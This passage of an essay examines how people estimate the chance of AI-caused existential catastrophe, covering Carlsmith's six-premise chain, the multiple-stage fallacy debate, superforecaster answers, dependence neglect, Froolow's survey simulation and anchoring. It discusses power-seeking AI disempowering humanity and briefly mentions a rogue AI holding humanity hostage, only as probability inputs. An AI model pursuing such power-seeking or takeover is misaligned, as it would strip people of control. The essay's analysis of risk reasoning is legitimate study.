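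Lifland, a forecaster, gave separate estimates of 30% for the six premises together and 35% to 40% for any existential catastrophe brought about by AI. His estimates imply that the chain misses between a seventh and a quarter of the risk. Carlsmith doubts that the missing routes make up anywhere near half of the risk from power-seeking AI. He points out that almost any story of such a catastrophe involves great damage and the disempowerment of humanity, so the premises requiring these exclude very little. Even if the missing routes did make up half, his total would only double, to 10%. Overlooked routes therefore can't explain much of the difference between his estimate and Soares's.

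Soares took the gap between 5% and 77% as a sign that he and Carlsmith disagreed about AI, not only about method. One disagreement is about how likely a trillion dollars of damage is to escalate to the loss of control over everything. Soares thinks few systems could do that much damage but be unable to kill everyone, so humanity would rarely get a warning. He also expects people to waste any warning they do get, as he believes they wasted the coronavirus pandemic. Carlsmith replied that if an AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, there would be a worldwide backlash, with research bans and intense cooperation between governments. But he had some sympathy with the point about capabilities and was thinking of revising premise 5 because of it. Doubling that premise from 40% to 80% would double his total to about 10%.

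Carlsmith thinks passing a stage can also make the next one less likely. A disaster is evidence that AI systems are dangerous, which raises the probability of a worse one, but it also frightens people into acting, which lowers that probability. Yudkowsky's charge depends on the first effect usually being larger than people allow for.

### Conditions for catastrophe and conditions for survival

Soares also objected to treating catastrophe, rather than survival, as the outcome that requires a chain of premises. In Carlsmith's version, catastrophe requires all six premises to be true, so one false premise is enough for survival. Someone who gives 50% to every premise therefore gets a 1 in 64 chance of catastrophe.

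One can just as easily build the chain from conditions for survival. Suppose humanity survives only if there is enough time to prepare, alignment is manageable, the leading developers are careful, their competitors are careful too, governments enforce the rules, and nobody steals a dangerous model. A person who gives each condition 80%, assuming the ones before it hold, gets a 26% chance of survival and a 74% chance of catastrophe. Giving 80% to each of Carlsmith's six premises feels equally moderate, but it produces a 26% chance of catastrophe.

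Carlsmith included a positively phrased version of his argument in an appendix because he thought people might consider it more virtuous to give low probabilities, whatever the claim. Soares objected that this version still let humanity survive if any one thing went right, so the 5% chance of catastrophe simply became a 95% chance of survival. He wanted a chain of conditions for survival to compare with the chain for catastrophe. His example had three conditions: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and is competent at it. With illustrative values of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%.

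Carlsmith found the exercise helpful but didn't accept that all three are necessary. Humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a mediocre research community might still solve an easy problem. This is the "overlooked routes" objection applied to the pessimist's chain.

Each product is a minimum probability for its own outcome. If Carlsmith's six premises give at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, and Soares's three conditions give at least a 22.5% chance of survival, the risk is between 5% and 77.5%. The remaining 72.5% covers cases where neither argument's conditions all hold. If half of those cases end badly, the total risk is about 41%. A user who fills in only one argument and treats its product as the final answer in effect assumes that every remaining case has the opposite outcome.

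Lifland had a more specific worry about framing, which was that Carlsmith's premises lead people to ask how likely a particular system, or group of systems, is to disempower humanity. Lifland would also ask how likely the world is to reach a state where nobody deploys such a system, much as a board-game player thinks about positions from which they can expect to win. If 20 developers each have an independent 95% chance of staying safe, the chance that all 20 do is only 36%, so picturing a single developer can make the overall risk look too low.

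Carlsmith thought that focusing on good end states would bring in too much else, including human misuse of AI and risks unrelated to AI. Lifland agreed that those were outside the scope of the work but still thought it important to know which states would be stable enough to prevent a catastrophe.

### Is the method at fault, or its users?

Carlsmith's main reply is that refusing to break a claim up can hide how many things have to go wrong. A prediction that on New Year's Day a shark will eat you while lightning strikes you, just after you win the lottery, has several improbable parts, and a good estimate has to account for each. Other claims only look that way because someone has cut them into pieces. He thinks the skill lies in choosing the right divisions and making any hidden factor that affects several stages a separate premise. For Trump, that could be whether he was "a really effective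 campaigner", the variable in the small model above. Carlsmith also defends three premises as close to the minimum for AI, since advanced systems have to exist, alignment has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to solve it.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, joked about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the mistaken belief that the chain rule of probability, a theorem, is false. He agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that people misuse the rule, by treating optional stages as required or by failing to imagine themselves in a world where the earlier stages have happened. But he thinks others have picked up the fallacy's name without the reasoning, and now dismiss any argument with several stages. In his example of proper conditioning, a team has noticed and fixed three problems with its AI, each only after it appeared. A team with that record is less likely to prevent a fourth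 problem than one that prevented the first three.

In 2026 the argument started again over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it and put the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment from misaligned AI at 2.6%, using five ways for humanity to escape. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, answered in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. These were the blogger's numbers:

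| Way of escaping | Chance that it works if the earlier ones failed | Chance that it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 30% |
| Better alignment methods succeed | 70% | 30% |
| A near miss leads people to shut the AI down | 60% | 40% |
| The AI isn't able to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% |

Bentham's Bulldog denied committing the multiple-stage fallacy, since he had explicitly assumed at each stage that the earlier ways of avoiding disaster had failed. He also thought his case differed from Silver's Trump forecast because Trump would very likely pass the later stages if he passed the early ones, whereas better methods would still have a good chance of working if ordinary training failed. He pointed out that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply at all.

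Harms replied that a person can say "this is conditional" and still not update far enough. He especially criticized the suggestion that an outside view of each step leaves plenty of uncertainty about many of them. Suppose someone gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, because that seems a reasonable default. The chance of surviving all hundred is then 37%, which implies a 63% chance that everyone dies. Harms also named routes to disaster that the five stages handle badly, such as a single rogue AI holding humanity hostage while most others are aligned, or people gradually giving up control to keep up with competitors. Bentham's Bulldog had counted misuse by humans separately, at 8%.

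One pair of numbers in the table supports Harms. Bentham's Bulldog gives ordinary training a 70% chance of working, then gives better methods the same 70% chance in the worlds where ordinary training has failed. Alignment ought to be harder in those worlds than he expected. If he lowered the second figure to 40%, the total would double to 5.2%. If he also lowered the chance of a successful shutdown from 60% to 40%, the total would reach 7.8%. Both totals are much higher than his 2.6% estimate but still far below the book's near-certainty. For the total to reach 50%, the five failure probabilities would need to average about 87%.

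### What the superforecasters did

The largest set of answers to Carlsmith's questions comes from superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in past forecasting tournaments. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with the company Good Judgment to have superforecasters review his work. In September 2022, 21 of them answered alone. They later discussed the questions as a team with others who had joined, and everyone could update their answers one last time in May 2023.

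The final medians for the six premises were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to 0.2%. The median of their overall estimates was 1%, five times as high. This looks like the multiple-stage fallacy, with the chain giving a lower answer than the direct question. But a product of medians doesn't have to equal the median of the products, even when every forecaster multiplies correctly. Three invented forecasters and a chain of two stages are enough to produce such a gap:

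| Forecaster | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| B | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| C | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 16% |

The two stage medians multiply to 4%, but the median total is 16%. If C changes both answers to 80%, the stage medians both become 80% and multiply to 64%, while the median total stays at 16%. So the product of the medians can be lower or higher than the median total without anyone making a mistake.

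In the real project, the product of the stages was sometimes above the overall estimate and sometimes below it. In the first round, in September 2022, the median estimates for the stages were 67.5%, 85%, 50%, 30%, 13.5% and 76.5%. They multiply to 0.9%, three times the median overall estimate of 0.3%. From that round alone, someone might have concluded that multiplying stages pushes the answer up.

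Individual answers are better evidence. The survey asked the superforecasters directly about the fallacy, namely whether multiplying their answers gave a significantly different figure from estimating the same thing in one go, and if so, in which direction. Their numbers allow part of this comparison. In the first round, 13 of the 21 gave an overall estimate that matches the product of their own six answers, allowing for rounding. Three gave an estimate higher than the product and one gave a lower one. The other four left gaps, gave ambiguous answers or had two sets of forecasts averaged together.

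The 13 forecasters whose answers matched probably did the multiplication and wrote down the result, which would mean they gave no independent direct estimate. Two of the three higher answers may be mistakes. One forecaster's answers multiply to 0.007%, but their overall estimate is 5%. Another's multiply to 0.4%, but their overall estimate is 15%. Both overall estimates equal the forecaster's answer on premise 5, so these two may have given a conditional probability by mistake. That leaves one person whose overall estimate was higher than the product (5% compared with 2.8%) and one whose estimate was lower (12% compared with 16%).

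The superforecasters were also willing to give extreme probabilities. In the first round, 19 of the 21 gave at least one answer of 5% or less, or 95% or more. Their final medians for the first three premises were all higher than Carlsmith's. Their overall probability is lower because they thought great damage unlikely even in a world with unsafe systems that are tempting to deploy, and permanent disempowerment very unlikely even after such damage. Their median of 5% for disempowerment is too low to be a hedge towards the middle. Their answers are consistent with both updating too little on the earlier stages and a considered belief that people would regain control.

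Their answers to some extra questions raise another difficulty. They gave an 80% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, but only a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by then. Together, these answers imply at least a 40% chance that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 without AGI existing. This is possible, because an APS system only has to beat the best humans at some powerful tasks, and because something can be feasible before anyone builds it. But the gap is wide enough to matter for the later premises. A forecaster who pictures a fairly limited system at premise 1 will find it hard to imagine it disempowering humanity at premise 5, while one who pictures AGI will give a lower number at premise 1 and may give a higher one later.

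They also gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control of AGI by 2200, assuming AGI by 2070. Multiplying by their 40% gives 2.4%, more than twice their 1% for the six premises. The shorter chain again produced a higher number, as Yudkowsky would expect, but this estimate also covers 130 more years.

### When people overrate a chain of events

Experiments suggest that people overestimate the chance of several likely events all happening, which is a reason to welcome the lower number that multiplication gives. In a 1973 study by the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel, people chose between betting that they would draw a red marble from a bag that was half red and betting that they would draw red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. Most preferred the seven draws, although the chance of winning that bet was only 48% (0.9⁷). They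 seem to have started from 90% and not adjusted down far enough. Someone who thinks an AI risk scenario is quite likely because each step in it is quite likely makes the same error, and multiplying the probabilities corrects it.

Bar-Hillel also offered a bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red. The chance of winning is 52%, but most people preferred the simple 50% bet. So people overestimate the chance that several events will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one of them will. The underestimation supports Soares and Lifland, because if there are many separate ways for AI to cause a catastrophe, a direct estimate may be too low even before anyone splits the argument into stages.

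In 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a more surprising error, the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. In their best-known problem, they described a woman named Linda who had been concerned with social justice as a student. About 85% of respondents ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

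They found something similar with professional forecasters in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The more detailed scenario received an estimate about three times as high, though it can't be more probable. A vivid account of how AI takes over could raise a reader's p(doom) in the same way.

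But we can't tell from the forecasters' error which of the two numbers was wrong. Perhaps the story led people to guess too high at 0.47%, or perhaps the people who got the bare question guessed too low because they never thought of Poland. In the second case, spelling out a route to the event improved the estimate by raising it.

The experiments and Yudkowsky's charge are also about different parts of the task. Bar-Hillel told people the contents of each bag, so they could go wrong only in combining the probabilities. Users of an AI risk model have to estimate the probabilities themselves and the software combines them, so any error is in the stage probabilities or in the choice of stages.

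A chain should therefore help most when it has a few necessary stages, when people have good evidence about each one, and when the alternative is a gut feeling based on a single gripping story. It should do most harm when someone guesses at many stages, when passing one stage should change their estimates for the rest, or when the outcome has several other routes. Adding stages also makes the product more sensitive to underestimating each one. If every stage really has a probability of 80%, a user with three stages has to lower each to about 63% to halve the product, but with six stages, lowering each to about 71% is enough.

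Avoiding extreme probabilities can also raise the answer. If two stages each have a true probability of 10% and a cautious person says 25% for both, the product rises from 1% to 6%. Whether hedging makes AI risk look too small or too large depends on how likely the stages really are, which is what the reviewers disagree about. If Soares's 69% is right, a cautious user who puts 70% on each of the six premises gets 12%, which is far too low. A user who copies Thorstad's answers but won't go below 5% will raise premise 3 from 0.1% and premise 5 from 0.5%, making the risk 500 times too high if Thorstad is right.

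## What goes wrong when dependence between the inputs is ignored?

Dependence neglect means treating events, inputs or errors as unrelated when they share causes. It can make the total risk look too small or too large, even when a user judges every stage accurately on its own.

The failure of one safety method can make the next more likely to fail. Properly conditional probabilities account for this kind of dependence between events, but they don't correct for dependence between a person's errors, as when someone who has read mostly alarming books sets every slider too high.

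### A hidden common cause

Suppose there is a 50% chance that alignment is hard, and that a catastrophe requires three safeguards to fail. Each safeguard has a 90% chance of failing if alignment is hard and a 10% chance if it isn't, so its overall chance of failing is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%. A user who enters 50% for each safeguard gets a 12.5% chance that all three fail.

To get the right answer, the user has to work out the two kinds of world separately. If the safeguards fail independently within each kind, the calculation is

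P(all three fail) = 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.3645 + 0.0005 = 36.5%

Nearly all of this comes from worlds where alignment is hard, because in those worlds the safeguards usually fail together. The chain rule gives the same answer if each input is conditional on the earlier failures. After one failure, the chance that alignment is hard rises from 50% to 90%, so the next safeguard has an 82% chance of failing. After two failures, the last safeguard has an 89% chance of failing. The product, 50% × 82% × 89%, is 36.5%. The user who entered 50% three times made the mistake Yudkowsky complained of, updating too little on the earlier stages.

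A shared cause can also make a chain of events less likely than the product of their separate probabilities. Suppose a disaster requires a developer to publish a dangerous model and outside researchers to miss its flaw. In an open industry, the developer has a 90% chance of publishing and the researchers have a 10% chance of missing the flaw. In a secretive industry, those chances are 10% and 90%. If the two kinds of industry are equally likely, each event has a 50% chance overall and the product is 25%, but the chance of both is only 9%.

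The events' individual probabilities leave a wide range of possible answers. The chance that n events all happen is at most the smallest of their probabilities and at least the sum of their probabilities minus (n − 1), or zero if that is negative. Three events at 50% can therefore all happen with any probability from 0% to 50%. For three events at 90%, the range is only 70% to 90%, so dependence matters less when every event is nearly certain.

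Many risk questions are about whether at least one thing goes wrong, and there a common cause has the opposite effect, lowering the probability. If the safeguards were independent, the chance of at least one failure would be 87.5%. In the example with the hidden cause, it is 63.5%, because the failures tend to occur together, which leaves more cases with none.

### Twelve secret labs

The Lifeboat Foundation's *AI Doom Calculator* (2026) makes this second mistake on a large scale. It compares a pause in the development of superintelligence with open development. The builders expect a pause to drive the work into secret labs, where "every lab must independently get alignment right". With 12 secret labs and a 38% chance of doom from each, the calculator shows a 99.7% risk from unaligned AI. Each lab has a 62% chance of success, so the figure is

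1 − 0.62¹² = 1 − 0.003 = 99.7%

The builders treat the labs separately because secret labs can't benefit from one another's breakthroughs. But even in secret, all 12 would probably start from the same published research and build similar systems, so whatever made alignment hard for one would make it hard for the rest. If they either all succeed or all fail, 12 labs are no more dangerous than one, and the risk is 38%.

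Most plausible cases lie between these two. In each invented case below, alignment is hard in 40% of worlds, and each lab's overall chance of failure is 38%.

| Each lab's chance of failure if alignment is hard | Each lab's chance of failure if it isn't | Chance that at least one of 12 labs fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 38% | 38% | 99.7% |
| 80% | 10% | 83% |
| 93.5% | 1% | 47% |

A single slider for the risk per lab can't distinguish independent risks from shared ones. It can also exaggerate how much the number of labs matters. Going from one lab to five raises the risk from 38% to 91% if the labs are independent, but the risk stays at 38% if all the labs would have the same outcome.

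In the open scenario, one successful lab is enough, because it tells the others how to make aligned AI. If 24 open labs each have an 8% chance of failing and their failures are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.08²⁴, which is practically zero. If the labs either all fail or all succeed, that chance is 8%. Assuming independence therefore favours open development, because it overstates the danger when every lab must succeed and understates it when one success is enough.

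The calculator then combines unaligned AI with nuclear war, nanotechnology, physics experiments and biotechnology by multiplying the chances of surviving each. The total risk is 99.87% for a pause and 17.6% for open development, and the page concludes that building beats pausing by 82 points. If the secret labs' outcomes are perfectly correlated and nothing else changes, the total risk for a pause falls to 75% and the gap to 57 points. The remaining 57 points come from other inputs, such as a risk per lab of 38% under a pause and 8% without one.

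Multiplying the five survival chances also assumes that the disasters are independent. Lifeboat Foundation explains that multiplying avoids double-counting worlds where two disasters would both occur, but the right correction depends on how often they coincide. Under a pause, the calculator puts nuclear doom at 31% and biotech doom at 24%, and a war between great powers might well cause both. The chance of at least one is 48% if they are independent, 55% if they never coincide, and 31% if biotech doom occurs only in worlds where nuclear doom would also occur.

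People also confuse independence with mutual exclusivity. The AI Safety Camp team's 2026 guide to its map calls the branches both independent and mutually exclusive. Two events that each have some chance of happening can't be both, because exclusivity makes the probability of A and B together zero, while independence makes it P(A) × P(B), which is above zero. The guide also explains that raising the probability of one branch lowers the others, which is a form of dependence. The mistake doesn't affect the map's total, because a weighted average over branches requires them to be exclusive, not independent. But it could lead a user to multiply the probabilities of two branches together.

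### Errors that lean the same way

Suppose a user correctly estimates each of six stages on the assumption that all the earlier ones occur, but is unsure of the numbers and gives each stage a range of 40% to 80%. Multiplying the middle values of 60% gives a total of 4.7%. The range around that total depends on how the user's errors at different stages are related.

Worst-case propagation multiplies the low ends of all the input ranges together, then all the high ends, which here gives a range of 0.4% to 26%. It shows the outer limits without estimating how likely they are. Carlsmith's range of about 1% to 40% came from this kind of calculation.

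The Analytica version of Carlsmith's model and the AI Safety Camp map use repeated random draws, with each input drawn independently. High draws on some stages mostly offset low draws on others, so extreme totals are rare. But if the user's errors share a source, they won't offset one another. In the extreme case, one draw applies to all six stages. The table assumes that every value within a range is equally likely.

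| How the errors are related | Average total | Range of totals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unrelated | 4.7% | about 2% to 9% (middle 90% of draws) |
| Identical on every stage | 7.4% | 0.5% to 23% (middle 90% of draws) |
| Worst case | none | 0.4% to 26% (full range) |

When the probabilities of different stages tend to be high or low together, their product is higher on average than if they varied independently. Suppose each of two stages is equally likely to have a probability of 20% or 80%. If the two are drawn independently, their product averages 25%. If they are always both low or both high, the product is either 4% or 64%, which averages 34%. Ignoring this dependence can therefore lower the central estimate and make a user look too certain.

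### "Dissolving" AI risk

The best-known calculation of this sort is *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, which a health economist who posts as Froolow entered in a 2022 essay contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker. Froolow surveyed 42 readers of three online forums where AI risk is a common topic, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. The respondents answered six questions adapted from Carlsmith, all conditional on someone inventing AGI. One of the new questions separated AI that escapes control from AI that people deliberately direct towards catastrophe.

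The average answers to the six questions ranged from 57% to 97% and multiplied to 18.7%. Froolow thought averaging hid how much the respondents differed, so he borrowed a method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why nobody has detected alien civilizations. A spreadsheet picked a random respondent's answer to each question, choosing separately each time, and multiplied the six answers. It did this 5,000 times.

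About half of the simulated totals were below 3%, and the headline figure was 1.6%. One very low answer makes the product tiny, and no later answer can raise it, since even multiplying by 100% leaves it unchanged. Froolow concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world, and that finding out whether we do is more useful than refining the average.

The 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds. The calculation converts each probability p to odds, p / (1 − p), multiplies the odds, takes the nth root, where n is the number of answers, and converts the result back to a probability. The ordinary mean of the same simulations was 9.65%.

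Critics in the comments objected that the method treats one person's six answers as unrelated. In one commenter's example, Aida gives 10% for every stage and Bjorn gives 99%. Her total is one in a million and his is 94%, so someone who trusts them equally gets 47%. The method instead creates simulated people by picking each answer at random from Aida or Bjorn. The ordinary mean is then only 2.6%, because one simulated person in 64 gets all six answers from Bjorn. If Aida and Bjorn differ because one of them misunderstands AI in general, most of the simulated people hold views that make little sense. The commenter added that learning Bjorn was wrong about one stage should reduce trust in his other answers.

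Another commenter proposed a test. If people's answers to different questions really are unrelated, shuffling them shouldn't change the distribution of totals. Froolow ran the comparison:

| How the answers are combined | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean of odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shuffled between respondents | 9.65% | 1.6% |
| Each respondent's six answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Shuffling nearly halved the ordinary mean, though missing answers may explain a little of the difference. Froolow had already acknowledged that the method is brittle when the answers are correlated, but thought an error of this size was tolerable when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. That is a fair defence of the claim that low totals are common, but a weaker defence of the 1.6% figure, which depends even more on the choice of average than on the shuffling. With each person's answers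 kept together, switching from the ordinary mean to the geometric mean lowers the result from 17.3% to 2.3%.

The geometric mean also can't serve as the overall probability if the simulated totals represent the worlds we might live in. In that case, by the law of total probability, the overall probability is the ordinary mean. One critic pointed out that 7.6% of the simulations had a risk above 35%. Those simulations alone contribute at least 0.076 × 35% = 2.7% to the overall probability, which is more than the geometric mean of 1.6%. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean for combining several people's opinions about one question, but that is a different task.

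A few very low answers also had a large influence. When Froolow removed the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question, the geometric mean rose to about 7%. The respondents' direct estimates of the overall risk had a geometric mean of 23.2%, ten times the 2.3% from their stage answers. The near-zero products probably account for much of that gap, but it would be worth asking those respondents which of their two numbers they believed.

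### What a Bayesian network costs

In a Bayesian network, the modeller can include the hidden cause as a variable and draw an arrow from it to everything it affects. The example with three safeguards needs seven probabilities, one for whether alignment is hard and two for each safeguard. With ten safeguards it would need 21, whereas a table covering every combination of ten yes-or-no safeguards, without the hidden cause, would need 1,023.

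A network accounts for dependence between inputs only if the modeller thinks to include it. *Individuals vs. BARD* (2020), a trial of software for building networks in groups, compares a network to a calculator, which combines numbers accurately but relies on people to enter the right ones. A user who gives each of three safeguards a 50% chance of failing and leaves out the difficulty of alignment will get the same 12.5% from a network as from multiplying the three numbers.

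The larger difficulty arises when many arrows point to the same variable. A variable with k yes-or-no causes needs a conditional probability table with 2ᵏ entries, which is 1,024 for ten causes. Few people could estimate each entry carefully, particularly for combinations of causes that nobody has observed.

A common shortcut, called noisy-OR, asks only how likely each cause is to produce the effect by itself. If cause i has strength sᵢ, and s₀ is the chance that something outside the model produces the effect, then

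P(effect | the causes present) = 1 − (1 − s₀) × the product of (1 − sᵢ) over the causes present

Suppose, with invented numbers, that poor testing has a 30% chance of causing a serious AI accident when present, theft of the model 20%, a reckless customer 10%, and other causes 2%. If testing is poor and someone steals the model, but no customer is reckless, the chance of an accident is 1 − 0.98 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 45%. If all three named causes are present, it is 1 − 0.98 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 51%. The modeller supplies four numbers instead of one for each of the eight combinations of named causes. With ten named causes, the modeller would supply 11 numbers instead of 1,024.

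The saving depends on another independence assumption, that each cause has its own separate chance of producing the effect. The formula fails when causes reinforce one another. For example, a stolen model might be harmless if its developer tested it well and very dangerous if not. The modeller would then need the full table for those two causes.

The Lifeboat formula for secret labs has the same form as noisy-OR, with 12 causes of strength 38% each and no outside cause. The builders could allow for a shared difficulty by adding one variable for whether alignment is hard and having every lab's chance of failure depend on it. The user would then have three sliders instead of one and could reach any result in the table of labs above.

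### How well people judge dependence

Leaving dependence to the user's intuition is more of a problem because people are not good at judging it. *Explaining away* (Liefgreen, Tešić and Lagnado, 2018) tested people on a pattern in which two unrelated causes become related once their effect is known. If a barn burns down, careless smoking and bad wiring both become more likely. If an investigator then finds that the wiring was faulty, smoking becomes less likely again.

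In one study, 197 participants reasoned about coins and a light bulb that comes on if at least one coin lands heads. With two fair coins, seeing the bulb on should raise the chance that the first coin landed heads from 50% to 67%. Learning that the second coin also landed heads should bring it back to 50%, but on average participants did not lower their estimates. If the bulb is on and the second coin landed tails, the first must have landed heads, yet participants put the chance of this at only 77% on average.

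In this group, 96% understood that the coins were independent before they saw the bulb. They had trouble using the evidence afterwards, and 76% of them never changed their probabilities. Another group, whose coins rarely landed heads, did somewhat better, but in one comparison they lowered their estimate by 14 points when they should have lowered it by 51. Liefgreen and colleagues suspect that some people took "probability" to mean the coin's built-in tendency to land heads, which the bulb can't change. If so, part of the result comes from people misunderstanding the question.

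The same pattern can arise in Carlsmith's chain. To answer premise 5, a user has to imagine that misaligned AI has caused great damage. That should raise the probability they give to alignment being very hard, and also to some developer having been unusually reckless. If they then picture a reckless developer, the damage is weaker evidence that alignment is hard, so their estimate of the chance of a still worse disaster should fall a little. The coin experiment suggests that many people wouldn't make this adjustment, which a network would make automatically.

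Dependent evidence causes a different problem. In *Integrating dependent evidence*, Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2018) told 200 people about a plane crash that had a 50% chance of having been caused by sabotage. Two experts, Bailey and Campbell, each had a 20% error rate when working alone. In one scenario Bailey had seen Campbell's report before writing her own, and in the other she hadn't. Participants said which scenario more strongly supported sabotage.

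The answer depends on what the reports say. In the researchers' illustration, seeing a correct report halves Bailey's error rate to 10% and seeing a wrong one doubles it to 40%. The probabilities of sabotage are then:

| Reports received | Bailey worked alone | Bailey saw Campbell's report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only Bailey's, which says sabotage | 80% | 84% |
| Both say sabotage | 94% | 90% |
| Bailey says sabotage, Campbell says not | 50% | 60% |

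When the two reports agree, Bailey's adds less evidence if she might have copied Campbell's. But when hers is the only one available, it is more reliable if she has seen Campbell's, because it then includes some of his information. And if she disagrees with him after reading his report, she presumably has a strong reason.

The researchers built a separate network for each participant from that person's own estimates of how Campbell's report would affect Bailey. When the reports agreed, 46% of people chose the answer that followed from their own estimates, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. With one report or two conflicting ones, they did no better than chance and still tended to prefer the independent expert. They seem to have learned that dependence weakens evidence and to have applied that rule where it doesn't hold.

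People can notice dependence and still fail to adjust for it. In *Reasoning about (In)Dependent Evidence*, Strittmatter, Pilditch and Lagnado (2024) gave 80 people one medical and one criminal case, each with two experts who agreed. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the second expert's dependence on the first at 46 when the second had read the first's report and 11 when not. But their final probabilities were about 84% in the first condition and 87% in the second, which was not a statistically significant difference. Similarly, someone could read ten estimates of p(doom), know that the ten people had read one another's work, and still count the estimates as ten independent opinions.

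These experiments gave members of the public short puzzles with most of the numbers supplied. People who work on AI risk may be better at spotting shared causes in their own field, but they also have to estimate how strong the dependence is. *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017) reviews methods for getting such estimates from experts, because records of how uncertain quantities vary together are often missing or too expensive to collect. The number of possible estimates grows quickly with the number of inputs, and a model with six inputs already has 15 pairs.

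For yes-or-no events, a conditional question can show how much dependence a user assumes. The Lifeboat calculator could have users enter the chance that a second secret lab fails, given that the first has failed. A user who still says 38% is treating the labs as independent, and one who says 100% thinks they would fail or succeed together. In the middle case from the table of labs, where the risk was 83%, the answer would be 69%.

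## Do default values and the choice of branches shape the answer?

If the Lifeboat builders added that slider, they would have to choose its starting value. Starting at 38% would nudge users towards assuming that labs fail independently, and starting at 100% towards assuming that they fail together. Setting everything to 50% isn't neutral either. Six stages at 50% multiply to 1.6%, while the AI Safety Camp map shows a total of 50% after a reset puts every box at 50%.

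The gap comes from the formulas. With every stage set to 50%, a chain halves the remaining probability at each stage. The map averages the risks in its five endings, so if every risk is 50%, the total is too, however the user divides up the worlds. Someone who resets the map and then moves only the splits will see no change in the total.

A user who leaves the sliders too close to 50% will therefore make opposite errors in the two tools. For example, a person's considered answers could give 16.4% in both. In the chain, those answers could be 74% for each of the six stages. In the map, they could be an 80% chance of an AI-driven world, with a 20% risk in that world and a 2% risk otherwise. If the person sets every slider a quarter of the way back towards 50%, the chain gives 9.9% and the map gives 23.8%.

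### How strongly a starting number pulls

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number they saw earlier. In the best-known experiment, from Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), people watched a wheel of fortune that the researchers had rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

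Dividing the difference between the two groups' medians by the difference between their anchors gives a measure of the pull, here 20 / 55, or 36%. It would be 0% if people ignored the wheel and 100% if they repeated its number.

Anchoring has been replicated in large studies. The Many Labs project, which repeated 13 psychology experiments with 6,344 people in 36 samples, included four estimation problems from Jacowitz and Kahneman's *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995). Most of the 13 effects were smaller than in the original papers, but anchoring was larger. *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias* reanalyzes the project's raw data and confirms that the effect is real.

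But the replication told people something true, such as that Chicago has more than 200,000 residents, and they could reasonably take a hint from the figure the researchers chose. A calculator that opens on an expert's numbers is closer to this design than to the wheel, which gave people a meaningless number.

The effect can also last. In another experiment, people compared each of 13 objects with its own random number before estimating anything. Each number still affected the estimate for its object, although 12 other questions came in between.

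### Sliders, warnings and expertise

Studies of survey sliders find weaker effects. *Where Should I Start?* (Liu and Conrad) reports four web experiments with 490 to 3,744 people each. On 101-point scales, significantly more people answered exactly 25, 50, 75 or 100 when the slider started at that number. On 7- and 21-point scales, the starting position had no consistent effect. *Slider bars in multi-device web surveys* (Maineri, Bison and Luijkx, 2021) also found that the starting position affected answers, in two surveys of University of Trento students with more than 10,000 responses in total.

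These surveys mostly asked questions such as how warmly people feel towards a politician, which they can answer without much calculation. Few people have a ready answer to Carlsmith's premise 5, so they have more reason to rely on the number on the screen. The wheel experiment, where people also had little idea of the answer, may be a better guide to how large the effect could be.

*A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson et al., 1996) found that an arbitrary number can influence people who pay attention to it, even if they don't compare it with anything. Warnings didn't seem to help much, but people who knew more about the subject were less susceptible.

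Knowledge doesn't fully protect people, though. In 1987 Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had students and estate agents visit a house and estimate its value, and gave different participants different asking prices. Both groups gave higher valuations when the asking price was higher, yet most of the agents denied using it. Psychologists have also looked for personality traits that make people resistant to this effect, but most of those findings have failed to replicate.

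### Starting from someone else's worldview

Noetel's app opens with Carlsmith's 2021 values, although Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate before the app appeared in 2023. There were no new values for the individual premises, so Noetel couldn't simply update the sliders. A visitor who changes only half of the sliders relies on estimates for the rest that Carlsmith may no longer hold.

Raising all six of Carlsmith's values by one percentage point increases their product only from 5.1% to 5.7%, but a pull as strong as the wheel's would have a much larger effect. Suppose a user would answer 80% to every premise on a blank form, which gives a product of 26%. If Carlsmith's values pulled each answer 36% of the way towards them, the product would fall to about 16%.

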